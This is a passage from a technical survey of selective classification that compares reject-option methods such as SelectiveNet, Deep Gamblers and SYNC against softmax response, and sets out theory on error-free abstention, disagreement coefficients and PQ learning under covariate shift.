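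In practice the classes share one network with K softmax outputs. For each class k, training raises output k on that class's examples while limiting a penalty for high values of the same output on other examples. Training also adjusts the weights on these penalties, and a single setting μ controls how strict the limits are. Gangrade and colleagues trained networks with 30 values of μ and tried 100 thresholds on each. Among the pairs that met the target on validation data, they kept the one with the highest coverage. Different targets can require different networks, although on CIFAR-10 the same network was best for all 20 targets they tried.

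They compared the methods using a ResNet-32 architecture. The table gives coverage at each joint error target.

| Dataset | Target | One-sided prediction | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 80.6% | 75.1% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 64.1% | 59.3% | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| SVHN | 2% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 81.6% |
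| Cats and dogs | 0.5% | 78.7% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 74.5% |

One-sided prediction had the highest coverage in every row. On CIFAR-10 at the 0.5% target, it beat softmax response by almost five points. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers often did worse than softmax response. For Deep Gamblers, Gangrade and colleagues searched payoffs from 1 to 2, which excludes the 2.2 that Liu and colleagues had found best on CIFAR-10 with another architecture. Gangrade and colleagues also tried more widely spaced payoffs up to 10, but the results got worse.

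The finished one-sided system uses the same rule as softmax response, predicting the label with the largest softmax output and answering if that output reaches a threshold. It has no learned selector, and its whole advantage in the table therefore comes from training the network differently.

### Do trained selectors select better?

A network trained to reject can beat an ordinary one either because it classifies better or because its selector ranks inputs better. Leo Feng and colleagues tested these explanations in 2022 by keeping the trained networks and replacing their selectors with softmax response. This lowered the error at every coverage and on every dataset they tested, without extra computation. They concluded that training to reject had produced better classifiers rather than better selectors. They also proposed adding an entropy term to the training loss, which improved the results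 further.

In *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison and tried to repair SelectiveNet's selection head. Their method, SYNC, adds the penalty (g − p_max^γ)² to SelectiveNet's loss, where p_max is the largest softmax output. This pulls the head towards the softmax score. The table shows selective risk in per cent, first with each method's own selector and then with softmax response. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class version of ImageNet.

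| Dataset and coverage | SelectiveNet: own / softmax | Deep Gamblers: own / softmax | SYNC: own / softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 10.38 / 4.18 | 13.54 / 4.40 | 3.96 / 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 9.75 / 1.15 | 10.00 / 1.45 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
| ImageNet-100, 50% | 5.51 / 4.51 | 18.85 / 6.17 | 3.25 / 5.60 |
| ImageNet-100, 20% | 4.37 / 0.93 | 18.73 / 2.67 | 1.27 / 2.33 |
| Stanford Cars, 50% | 15.53 / 15.43 | 21.76 / 14.42 | 15.26 / 15.17 |
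| Stanford Cars, 20% | 7.96 / 8.49 | 18.10 / 8.21 | 7.93 / 7.90 |

On CIFAR-100, replacing SelectiveNet's learned selector with softmax response cut the error at 20% coverage from 9.75% to 1.15%, using the same trained network. The learned reserve in Deep Gamblers was an even worse selector. On ImageNet-100 it hardly ranked the inputs, so rejecting some of them did little to reduce the full-coverage error of 20.78%. Liu and colleagues had warned that at high payoffs the reserve becomes so small that rounding errors distort it, which may have happened here.

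Mishra and colleagues blame overfitting for the failure of SelectiveNet's selection head. The head learns which examples are hard from their training losses, but a large network eventually fits almost all its training examples, so few of them still have high losses.

The loss has another weakness at low coverage. For a fixed predictor and coverage, the selective risk is lowest when the selection head outputs 1 for the examples with the smallest losses and 0 for the rest. Training the head for 80% coverage therefore does not reward ranking the inputs it accepts, but a system that must answer only 20% of inputs needs that ranking.

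Gangrade and colleagues tried 40 training targets for SelectiveNet, with 100 thresholds for each, and it still had lower coverage than softmax response in most of their tests. Trying many targets matters because a comparison could be unfair to SelectiveNet at coverages far from its training target. The original experiments adjusted the target to the coverage.

SYNC gives the best evidence for a trained head. On ImageNet-100, its head beat its own network's softmax response at every coverage from 20% to 90%. On Stanford Cars the two were about equal, and on CIFAR-100 softmax response was usually better. The exponent γ also has a large effect. On CIFAR-100 at 60% coverage, the head's error was 6.2% with γ = 0.5 and 12.8% with γ = 2.5, while softmax response on the same two networks gave 6.5% and 5.4%. Mishra and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for the head's CIFAR-100 results and γ = 2.5 for the softmax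 response results, so the two SYNC figures in the CIFAR-100 rows come from different networks.

Their tables leave out an ordinary network with softmax response below full coverage, so they can't show whether training a selector is worthwhile. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes that baseline. In one of its comparisons at 90% coverage, the baseline had an error of 6.4%, against 6.6% for Deep Gamblers, 7.1% for SelectiveNet and 7.3% for self-adaptive training. When softmax response replaced their own selectors, SelectiveNet improved to 6.8% and self-adaptive training to 6.7%. The margins of error are about half a percentage point, so the benchmark gives no clear reason to prefer any of the three methods to ordinary training.

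A designer who has already trained a network with a selector can compare the selector with softmax response on held-out data with almost no extra work. A learned selector is more useful in regression, where there is no softmax output to compare it with. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet on 1,030 concrete mixtures, predicting their strength from ingredients and age. At full coverage, its mean squared error was about the same as that of Monte Carlo dropout (38.5 against 39.0), but at 70% coverage it was lower (27.9 against 33.7). SelectiveNet also needed only one pass through the network for each prediction, compared with 200 for dropout.

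## What can be learned without error when rejection is allowed

The methods described so far reduce errors but rarely eliminate them. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a classifier could learn from a finite sample to make no errors on the inputs it answers. A classifier can do this by rejecting everything, so the useful measure is coverage. If the labels contain no noise and the true rule belongs to a family the designer knows, coverage can range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the family and the distribution of inputs. With noisy labels, a classifier can at best match the most accurate rule in the family.

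### Answering where all consistent rules agree

Let F be a family of two-class rules, such as all the straight lines that could divide a plane into two classes. Assume one rule in F, f\*, labels every input correctly. After seeing m labelled examples, the learner discards every rule that gets any of them wrong. The remaining rules form the version space. The learner answers an input only if all these rules give it the same label.

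This strategy never makes an error. The true rule f\* is right on every training example, so it is always in the version space. If all the rules in that space agree on an input, they agree with f\*.

No other error-free strategy answers more inputs. If two rules consistent with the training sample disagree on an input x, either could be the true rule, so any answer to x could be wrong. A strategy that is certain to make no errors must therefore reject x.

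Thresholds on a line are the simplest example. Each rule labels an input positive if it is at or above some value t. The thresholds that fit the training examples lie between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, so the classifier rejects only inputs in that gap. To bound the probability that a new input falls in the gap, we can group it with the m training inputs. All m + 1 come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the new one. The new input is in the gap only if it is the closest of them to the true threshold on its side, and at most two inputs are. The probability of rejection is therefore at most 2/(m + 1), which is 2% for 99 examples.

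A classifier that had to answer everything could put its threshold in the middle of the gap and would be wrong on about 0.5% of inputs. Guaranteeing no errors therefore takes about four rejections for every error prevented.

### Coverage in good and bad cases

For a finite family of |F| rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

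The proof covers every group of rules that disagree on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A whole group can stay in the version space only if none of the m examples falls where its rules disagree, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|F| groups, so the probability that any of them survives is at most 2^|F| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

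With 100 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the classifier rejects at most 7.4% of inputs. The corresponding bound for a classifier that answers everything depends on ln |F| instead of |F|, and limits its error rate to 0.9%. For some families, the factor of |F| is unavoidable. Suppose each of 100 rules marks a different rare input as positive and everything else as negative. A negative example eliminates at most one rule, so until the positive input appears, the classifier has to reject every rare input it hasn't seen. For other families, the bound is much looser than necessary. With 1,000 possible thresholds and 1,000 examples, it allows a rejection rate of about 70%, while the argument about the gap gives 0.2%.

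Coverage can be much lower for infinite families of classifiers. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(", with one class on each arc. A line halfway between the arcs classifies everything correctly. But a line can touch an arc at a single new point, and shifting it slightly separates that point from all the training examples on the same arc. Lines that fit the training examples can therefore give the point either label, so the classifier must reject it. This is true of every new point, however many training examples there are, so coverage is zero.

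Coverage recovers when the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions. The version space of a linear classifier depends only on the corners of each class's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains its examples. When the examples lie on the arcs, every one is a corner, but in a normal sample with k measurements per input, the expected number of corners grows only as (ln m)^(k−1). El-Yaniv and Wiener use this to prove that the rejection rate falls to zero at a rate of (ln m)^(k²)/m, for a fixed δ. Ignoring constants, this bound drops below 1 only at about 5,500 examples for two measurements and about 25 trillion for three, though actual rejection rates may be much lower.

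For linear classifiers, the system can apply the strategy by running two fast checks on each new input instead of listing the version space. It first adds the input to the training set as a positive example and checks whether a line (or a plane, in higher dimensions) can still separate the classes. It then repeats the check with the input as a negative example. If both checks succeed, the system rejects the input. If only one succeeds, it answers with the label used in that check.

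When there is no noise, the same checks can improve any other confidence score, because the system can answer every input on which all hypotheses in the version space agree, even if the input's score is low. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that this improved the risk-coverage curve of distance from the decision boundary, the usual confidence score for linear classifiers.

### Matching the best rule when labels are noisy

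A single wrong label can make this strategy fail, either by leaving no consistent rule or by eliminating the true rule and leaving others that agree on a wrong answer. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) proposed a version that tolerates noise, called the low-error strategy. Here f\* is the rule in F with the lowest true error rate, which may be above zero, and f̂ is the rule with the fewest training errors. The strategy keeps every rule whose training error is at most 2σ above that of f̂, and answers with f̂(x) only where all these rules agree.

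The number σ limits how far any rule's training error is likely to be from its true error. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, use

σ = 2√((2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m).

Here d is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that the rules in F can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 3 for lines in a plane. With high probability, the training error of f\* is at most its true error plus σ, and the true error of f̂ is at most its training error plus σ. The true error of f\* is no higher than that of f̂, so f\* is among the rules that the strategy keeps. Wherever those rules all agree, the strategy gives the same answer as f\*. Wiener and El-Yaniv call such a classifier pointwise-competitive.

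The selective classifier's answers can still be wrong. Suppose the true rule is a threshold but a random 10% of labels are flipped. Then even f\* is wrong on 10% of inputs, and the selective classifier is wrong on 10% of the inputs it answers. Chow's rule would treat all inputs alike, because the largest posterior is 0.9 everywhere. But the low-error strategy rejects inputs near the threshold, because the sample doesn't determine their most likely label.

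To apply the strategy to a single input x, the system can retrain while forcing the opposite label on x, and reject x if the training error rises by at most 2σ. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this increase the disbelief index and also use it as a confidence score. Finding the rule with the fewest errors is computationally hard, so they approximated it with linear support vector machines. For each test input, they retrained on 11 resampled training sets and took the median index.

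The disbelief index did better than distance from the boundary on five of six medical datasets and about equally well on the sixth. Each run used 100 training examples, and results were averaged over 500 runs. On the Pima dataset, the error rate fell to zero with the disbelief index as rejection increased, but never fell below 8% with the distance score. These results have no formal guarantee because of the approximations, and repeated retraining is slow.

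### The disagreement coefficient

How much the low-error strategy rejects depends on how widely the nearly best rules disagree. Consider all the rules that differ from f\* on at most a share r of inputs. The disputed region contains every input on which at least two of these rules disagree. The disagreement coefficient θ, introduced by Steve Hanneke for a different purpose, is the largest value of

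(share of inputs in the disputed region)/r

over all r above some minimum.

For thresholds, the rules within r of f\* have thresholds up to r away on either side, measured by the share of inputs in between. The disputed region therefore has size 2r, and θ is 2. On the two arcs, a line can cut off any short stretch of either arc, so every input lies in the disputed region for the rules within r of f\*. The ratio is therefore 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks. For linear classifiers through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions, θ grows at most in proportion to √k.

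Wiener and El-Yaniv's bound also needs a condition on the noise, called a Bernstein condition. It requires any rule that is almost as accurate as f\* to agree with f\* on almost all inputs:

share of inputs on which f and f\* differ ≤ B · (error of f − error of f\*)^β,

with B ≥ 1 and β between 0 and 1. The rejection rate is then at most B · θ · (4σ)^β. In the best case, β = 1, this falls roughly as 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Without noise, the rejection rate for thresholds falls as 1/m.

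Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, removed the Bernstein condition and replaced 2σ with an allowance that shrinks when f̂ has few training errors. With A = 4d ln(16em/(dδ)) and R\* as the error rate of f\*, their rejection rate is at most θ · R₀, where

R₀ = 2R\* + 11A/m + 6√(A·R\*/m).

The table shows the approximate rejection rates that the allowances imply for both strategies. It uses the threshold example with 10% flipped labels, δ = 0.05 and a threshold in the middle of the distribution.

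| Training examples | Low-error strategy | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 1.5% |

With 10,000 examples, f̂ would place the threshold well within 1% of the right position. Most of these rejections therefore occur because the general bounds are conservative, since they have to hold for every distribution.

The bound θ · R₀ never falls below 2θR\*, however large the sample. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv give an example in which rejections do persist as the sample grows. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, every label is negative, and F has only two rules. One wrongly marks the lowest 5% of inputs as positive, and the other wrongly marks the highest 5%. The two rules are equally good, so a classifier that must match every best rule has to reject both ends, or 10% of inputs. A simpler rule outside F would make no errors.

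### Asking for labels only in the disputed region

In active learning, an algorithm receives many unlabelled inputs and selects which ones a person should label. In one old approach, the person labels an input only if the rules still under consideration disagree on it. The matching selective classifier would reject exactly these inputs. When the rules are thresholds and the labels have no noise, the probability that the next input needs a label after m inputs is about 2/(m + 1), so the number of labels grows slowly. If the threshold is in the middle of the distribution, about 18 of the first 10,000 inputs need labels.

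Gelbhart and El-Yaniv proved that this connection extends to noisy labels. Pointwise-competitive classifiers can have a rapidly falling rejection rate if and only if the disagreement coefficient grows no faster than a power of ln(1/r) as r shrinks. The same condition determines whether their active learning algorithm can save an exponential number of labels.

Suppose some rule differs from f\* on only a share 1/m of inputs, including x. A sample of m examples misses all of these inputs with probability at least 1/4. When it does, the sample gives no evidence about which of the two rules is better, so the classifier has to reject x. The rejection rate can therefore be low only if the rules this close to f\* together disagree with it on few inputs.

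### Faster learning when rejection has a cost

A pointwise-competitive classifier can reject as often as necessary. In 2004, Freund, Mansour and Schapire limited both errors and rejections with a classifier that takes a weighted vote of all the rules, giving less weight to rules with more training errors, and rejects when the vote is close. According to El-Yaniv and Wiener, if the best rule has error rate ε, then for large samples this classifier's error rate is at most about 2ε and its rejection rate at most about 5ε. Using the best rule without rejection would give an error rate of ε, so these bounds don't show that rejection helps.

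Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) analysed learning under Chow's loss, which assigns a fixed penalty c to each rejection. Their bounds, like those for ordinary classification, improve when few inputs have posterior probabilities near a threshold between two decisions. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, showed that allowing rejection can make such conditions unnecessary for fast rates.

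Without a reject option or a noise condition, the chosen rule's error rate can exceed the best rule's by about √(d/m), and no method can do better in general. The difficulty comes from rules that have nearly the same error rate but disagree on many inputs. Suppose two rules have the same error rate and disagree on 20% of inputs. With two classes, exactly one rule is right on each of those inputs, so each rule is wrong on half of them, which adds 10 percentage points to its error rate. If each rejection counts as c = 0.49 of an error, rejecting all of those inputs adds only 9.8 points. A classifier that answers only where the two rules agree therefore does better than either rule, and the learner doesn't have to find out which rule is better.

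Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm uses half the sample to find f̂ and the other nearly best rules. It pairs f̂ with each of them, forming classifiers that reject where the pair disagrees, and uses the other half to choose the classifier with the lowest cost. If c = 1/2 − p, this cost exceeds the error rate of f\* by at most a constant times

(d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/(m · p).

For fixed p, the new bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/m, but its constant is large when the rejection penalty c is only slightly below 1/2. Ignoring other constants and δ, the bound becomes smaller than √(d/m) at about 700 examples per unit of VC dimension when c = 0.25, and about two million when c = 0.49.

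A problem with a single input shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the input's label is positive with probability η, which is very close to 1/2. A classifier that must answer has to determine whether η is above or below 1/2, which takes about 1/ε² labels, where ε is the distance between η and 1/2. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains why rejection avoids this. At c = 0.49, a confidence interval for η of width 0.005 is enough. If the interval contains 1/2, it lies entirely between 0.49 and 0.51, where rejecting is the best choice. If it doesn't, the better label is known. A 95% interval that narrow takes about 150,000 labels, however small ε is. At c = 0.25, the same argument needs an interval of width 0.125 and about 250 labels.

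Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy applied the idea to active learning in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021). For thresholds at a fixed rejection cost, the number of labels needed to come within ε of the best rule grows as ln²(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² without rejection. Their algorithm requests labels in the disputed region and measures how much the remaining rules disagree. If they still disagree a lot after many labels, it stops and rejects where two of them differ. The label bound also contains a factor of 1/p², which is 10,000 at c = 0.49, so the savings at that rejection cost appear only for very small ε.

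These results compare a classifier that can reject with the best classifier that cannot. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, point out that the savings in labels disappear if the best classifier can also reject. The algorithm would then have to determine whether a posterior is just above or just below the rejection threshold, which again takes about 1/ε² labels.

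A similar speed-up is possible even when the data don't come from a fixed distribution. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) presents an algorithm that sees the predictions of N experts in each round, answers or rejects, and then learns the right answer. It weights the experts by their past accuracy and rejects more often when the weighted vote is close. If the majority label has 80% of the weight, the algorithm rejects with probability 40%. Counting each error as 1 and each rejection as c, its expected total loss exceeds the best expert's number of errors by at most ln N/(2(1 − 2c)), regardless of the number of rounds. For 100 experts and c = 0.49, that is 115. The usual bound without rejection is about 1,500 after a million rounds and keeps growing.

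Recent work has extended the theory from costs to error limits. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) study the same problem as Rava and Gang, with a separate error limit for each class. They determine, up to logarithmic factors, how fast excess rejections can shrink as the sample grows if the method must work for every distribution. They also propose surrogate losses that make the problem manageable for neural networks.

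### Why deep networks fall outside the theory

The guarantees based on agreement require a family of rules that is small compared with the sample. A large neural network can fit almost any labels, including the randomly changed ones in Huang and colleagues' experiments. If a new photograph were added to the training set, a large network could probably fit it whether it was labeled a cat or a dog. The version space therefore contains networks that disagree about almost every new input, and the strategy rejects almost everything. Allowing for noise makes this worse, because once the VC dimension reaches 1% of the sample size, the allowance 2σ exceeds 1 and the low-error strategy keeps every rule in the family.

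Computation is another obstacle. Zhu and Nowak note that minimising the number of training errors is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, and that the only known general way to check for disagreement is to list the rules. Their algorithm avoids both steps by fitting the posterior with squared-error regression. It computes the range of posteriors that fit the data well and rejects an input if the whole range is close to 1/2. But the main guarantee assumes that the family contains the true posterior and that the regression finds the best fit, and training a deep network ensures neither. All the results except the online one also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

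*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) adapts the version space to deep learning by freezing most of the network. The frozen part turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the version space covers only the possible final stages that turn embeddings into labels. The method assumes that a label's lead over the others changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. If a labelled image's label leads by at least 1, every allowed final stage must give that label to all images whose embeddings are within a distance of 1/L. The system answers when the labelled images leave only one possible label for a new image.

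Adding these forced labels to the training examples doesn't force any more labels, so certified answers can't spread from one image to the next. On fixed sets of CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, the method certified a useful share of answers from a small number of labels. Each certificate depends on the assumed value of L, so a certified answer can be wrong if the true labels change more abruptly between neighbouring embeddings than L allows.

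## Rejection when test inputs come from a different distribution

Almost all the guarantees so far assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. If the input distribution changes, a threshold can miss its error target even if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A learner can still guarantee few errors on the new inputs if it sees some of them without labels and is allowed to reject inputs. However, it can't guarantee that it will answer many of them, and the computation is hard unless the training inputs follow a convenient distribution.

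### How a tuned threshold fails

Suppose a system receives easy and hard inputs. At its threshold, it answers 80% of the easy ones with a 1% error rate and 50% of the hard ones with a 20% error rate. The designer chose this threshold for a 2.5% error target, using calibration data in which 10% of the inputs were hard.

| Share of hard inputs | Coverage | Joint error | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
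| 10% (calibration data) | 77% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 65% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

The rows differ only in their mix of inputs, a change known as covariate shift. More calibration data would give a more precise estimate of the 2.2% but wouldn't help with the other two rows. Chow's rule with true posteriors is safer because its selective risk cannot exceed c, whatever the mix.

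Zhou and Wang isolated the effect of a shift by splitting the same simulated data in two ways. When the calibration and test data both contained all six groups of inputs, the tighter of their guaranteed methods missed the target in at most 1% of trials. The failure rates of up to 30% mentioned earlier came from calibrating on three groups and testing on the other three. With real detectors of AI-generated images, failure depended on which three image generators were new. At a 20% target, the system never failed if the test data included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed if it included all three.

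Another approach is to set a threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. In the simulation, this cut failures to at most 7%, but at a 10% target it reduced coverage from 62% to 2%.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used Learn then Test to choose thresholds that limit the share of false detections in a system that detects cars with LiDAR, a laser scanner. Some thresholds chosen for nearby cars failed to keep this share within the limit for distant ones, and some chosen in clear weather failed in rain. The AUROC, which measures only ranking, did not fall in rain, so checking it alone would have missed the problem. These results depend on treating every frame as independent, although neighbouring frames of a recording are very similar. When Patel and Jung treated each recording as a single sample instead,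 they had too few samples to tell whether the thresholds failed.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, defined a learning problem that allows any shift in the inputs. The learner gets n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q. The same unknown rule f determines the labels under both, and f belongs to a known family C with VC dimension d. The learner outputs a predictor h and a region S of inputs to answer. It PQ-learns C if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

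(rejection rate on P) + (joint error on Q) ≤ ε,

for every f in C and every pair P and Q.

Limiting rejections on Q would seem more natural, but no learner can do that in general. If Q produces only inputs that P never does, the training labels may reveal nothing about the right answers, and the learner must reject or guess. What it can guarantee depends on how much the distributions overlap:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q).

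TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. In the table's example, moving from 10% to 50% hard inputs gives a distance of 0.4, so a system that rejects 1% of inputs from P rejects at most 41% of inputs from Q. Another bound, from Goldwasser and colleagues, is much tighter here. If no input is more than Λ times as common under Q as under P, the rejection rate on Q is at most Λ times the rate on P. Hard inputs became five times as common, so Λ is 5 and the limit is 5%.

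People who are rare in the training data may get most of the rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases instead of collecting more representative data.

### Why the learner must see test inputs

Suppose inputs are points on a line, f labels one unknown interval positive, and all the training examples are negative. The positive interval must lie in a single gap between neighbouring training examples, or beyond the outermost example on either side. Any new point could be in the interval, so a learner that answers only where all consistent rules agree would reject every new point, even if P and Q were the same.

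A learner that sees the test inputs can count how many fall in each gap. If it rejects the gaps with more than k test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else, it makes at most k errors, because only one gap can contain positives.

Without test inputs, the learner has to choose in advance which gaps to reject, and it must accept most of them to keep rejections on P low. The positive interval could lie in an accepted gap, and if every input from Q fell in that interval, every answer would be wrong. An adversary can do the same to any fixed system by finding one input that the system gets wrong and submitting it repeatedly.

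### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rules that fit the training data but disagree with the predictor on many test inputs:

1. Choose the predictor h in C with the fewest training errors. Without noise, it has none.
2. Find the rule c in C that disagrees with h on as many still-accepted test inputs as possible, while agreeing with h on every training example.
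3. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject all inputs on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Step 2 can use the same error-minimising program as step 1. The learner builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each accepted test input, given the opposite of h's label. A single disagreement with h on a training example then adds more errors than disagreeing with h on every accepted test input could remove.

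The errors are limited because the true rule f is a candidate in step 2. Since f agrees with h on the training data, the algorithm could have picked f and continued if h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

The algorithm never rejects a training example, which limits how often it rejects inputs from the training distribution P. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and fewer than 1/ε rules define the rejected region. A region defined by so few rules is unlikely to contain a large part of P but none of the n training examples.

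Let

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With ε = ε\*, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the algorithm rejects at most a fraction ε\* of P and has a joint error of at most 2ε\* on Q. For intervals (d = 2), with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples from each distribution, the limits are 13% for rejections and 26% for errors. With a million examples from each, they are 1.5% and 3.1%.

Without a shift, error rates can fall roughly as d/n instead of √(d/n). The rate is slower under a shift because rejections accumulate over the rounds. Each rule can add rejections of about d/n, so 1/ε rules can add d/(nε), which equals ε when ε is √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate, however many unlabelled test inputs it sees.

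Label noise weakens the guarantee further. If the best rule in C is wrong on up to a fraction η of inputs under both distributions, no algorithm can always keep both rates below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is about 3.5%.

### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. In one set, the other half was upper-case versions of the same letters. In the other, it was 3,000 copies of each of eight images that a classifier had got wrong, with one pixel in each copy changed by a barely visible amount.

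One variant of Rejectron ignores the labels. A one-round simplification of this variant trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejects those that clearly look like test images. In experiments with a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on the test images and rejected few images from the training distribution P.

SelectiveNet, which chooses what to reject without seeing test images, had an error rate of 0.81% on the upper-case mix after rejecting 46% of the images. Its published error rate on the adversarial set is 77%. This figure must cover only the near-copies, because SelectiveNet labels the ordinary half almost perfectly, which would keep the error rate of the whole set below 56%.

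### Charging for each rejection

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the slow √(d/n) rate by returning to Chow's fixed rejection cost c. Their learner considers every rule that fits the training labels and calculates what its total cost on the test inputs would be if that rule were true. It then chooses the rejections that make the worst of these costs as small as possible. The average cost is at most

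c · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

For intervals and 10,000 examples, the last term is only 0.6%. The lower bound doesn't apply because this method directly minimises the cost on the test inputs, without a separate limit on rejecting inputs from P. The formula limits the expected cost, so the cost on a particular sample can exceed that limit.

### Making the computation feasible

Rejectron calls a program that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, even a noisy one. Finding this rule is NP-hard even for simple families of rules, so later work has tried to replace the program or avoid it.

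*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that a weaker learning algorithm is enough, one that has to handle noise in only one of the two labels. This is called reliable learning. The paper's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first separates the inputs that the classifier h labels 0 from those it labels 1. Within each group, it repeatedly trains another classifier to pick out test inputs while almost never picking training inputs, and rejects the inputs picked.

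The separation matters when, for example, C contains only straight lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. The learner has to reject both v and −v, but every line through the origin puts them on opposite sides. After the separation, each part contains only one point from each pair, so a line can divide the training point from the test point.

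Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that an efficient PQ learner gives an efficient reliable learner. PQ learning is therefore probably hard even for conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions at once. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would solve the long-standing open problem of learning DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conjunctions such as "(a and b) or (c and not d)".

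Assumptions about the training inputs make faster algorithms possible. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) assume that these inputs are normally distributed or are uniformly random bits, and allow any test distribution. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average squared value is much larger on the test inputs than on the training distribution, and rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest. For noiseless linear classifiers with k normally distributed measurements, it runs in time k^(O(log 1/ε)), while previous methods took time exponential in a power of k.

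*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to DNF formulas. Both methods need two polynomials, one above the true rule and one below it at every input. The 2024 method requires the average squared gap between them to be small on the training distribution, while the 2026 method requires only a small average gap, which polynomials of much lower degree can achieve. Like Slice-and-Dice, the newer method filters the inputs predicted 0 separately from those predicted 1.

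For formulas with s conjunctions over k random bits, the running time fell from about k^(√s) to k^(O(log² s)). Neither running time is practical for large formulas. With 1,000 conjunctions, log² s is about 100 in base 2, before multiplying by the hidden constant.

| Method | Training inputs | What it can learn efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Rejectron (2020) | any | families of limited VC dimension, given an error-minimising program |
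| Slice-and-Dice (2021) | any | the same, given a reliable learner; parities without assuming one |
| Outlier removal (2024) | normal or random bits | linear classifiers, for a fixed ε; small decision trees on random bits, in slightly more than polynomial time |
| Iterative Chow Filtering (2026) | random bits, for DNFs | DNF formulas, in slightly more than polynomial time |

(A parity rule checks whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd.)

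Rejecting whole test sets instead of single inputs doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for arbitrary training distributions, an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole test sets could be turned into an efficient PQ learner. The paper also showed that a learner can PQ-learn linear classifiers efficiently under any training distribution if it may request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test data.

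### Knowing when to stop acting

A self-driving car makes a series of decisions, and one wrong turn changes what it sees afterwards. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to systems that imitate an expert. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in a test environment. For example, it might have full driving records from one city but only dashcam video from another. The learned policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

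Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would require about H² times as many recorded runs, because the allowed error has to cover every step. The new algorithm, SeqRejectron, works with whole runs instead. It picks several policies that match all the expert's recorded actions, one to follow and a few to serve as validators. The system follows the first policy until any validator would act differently, then stops.

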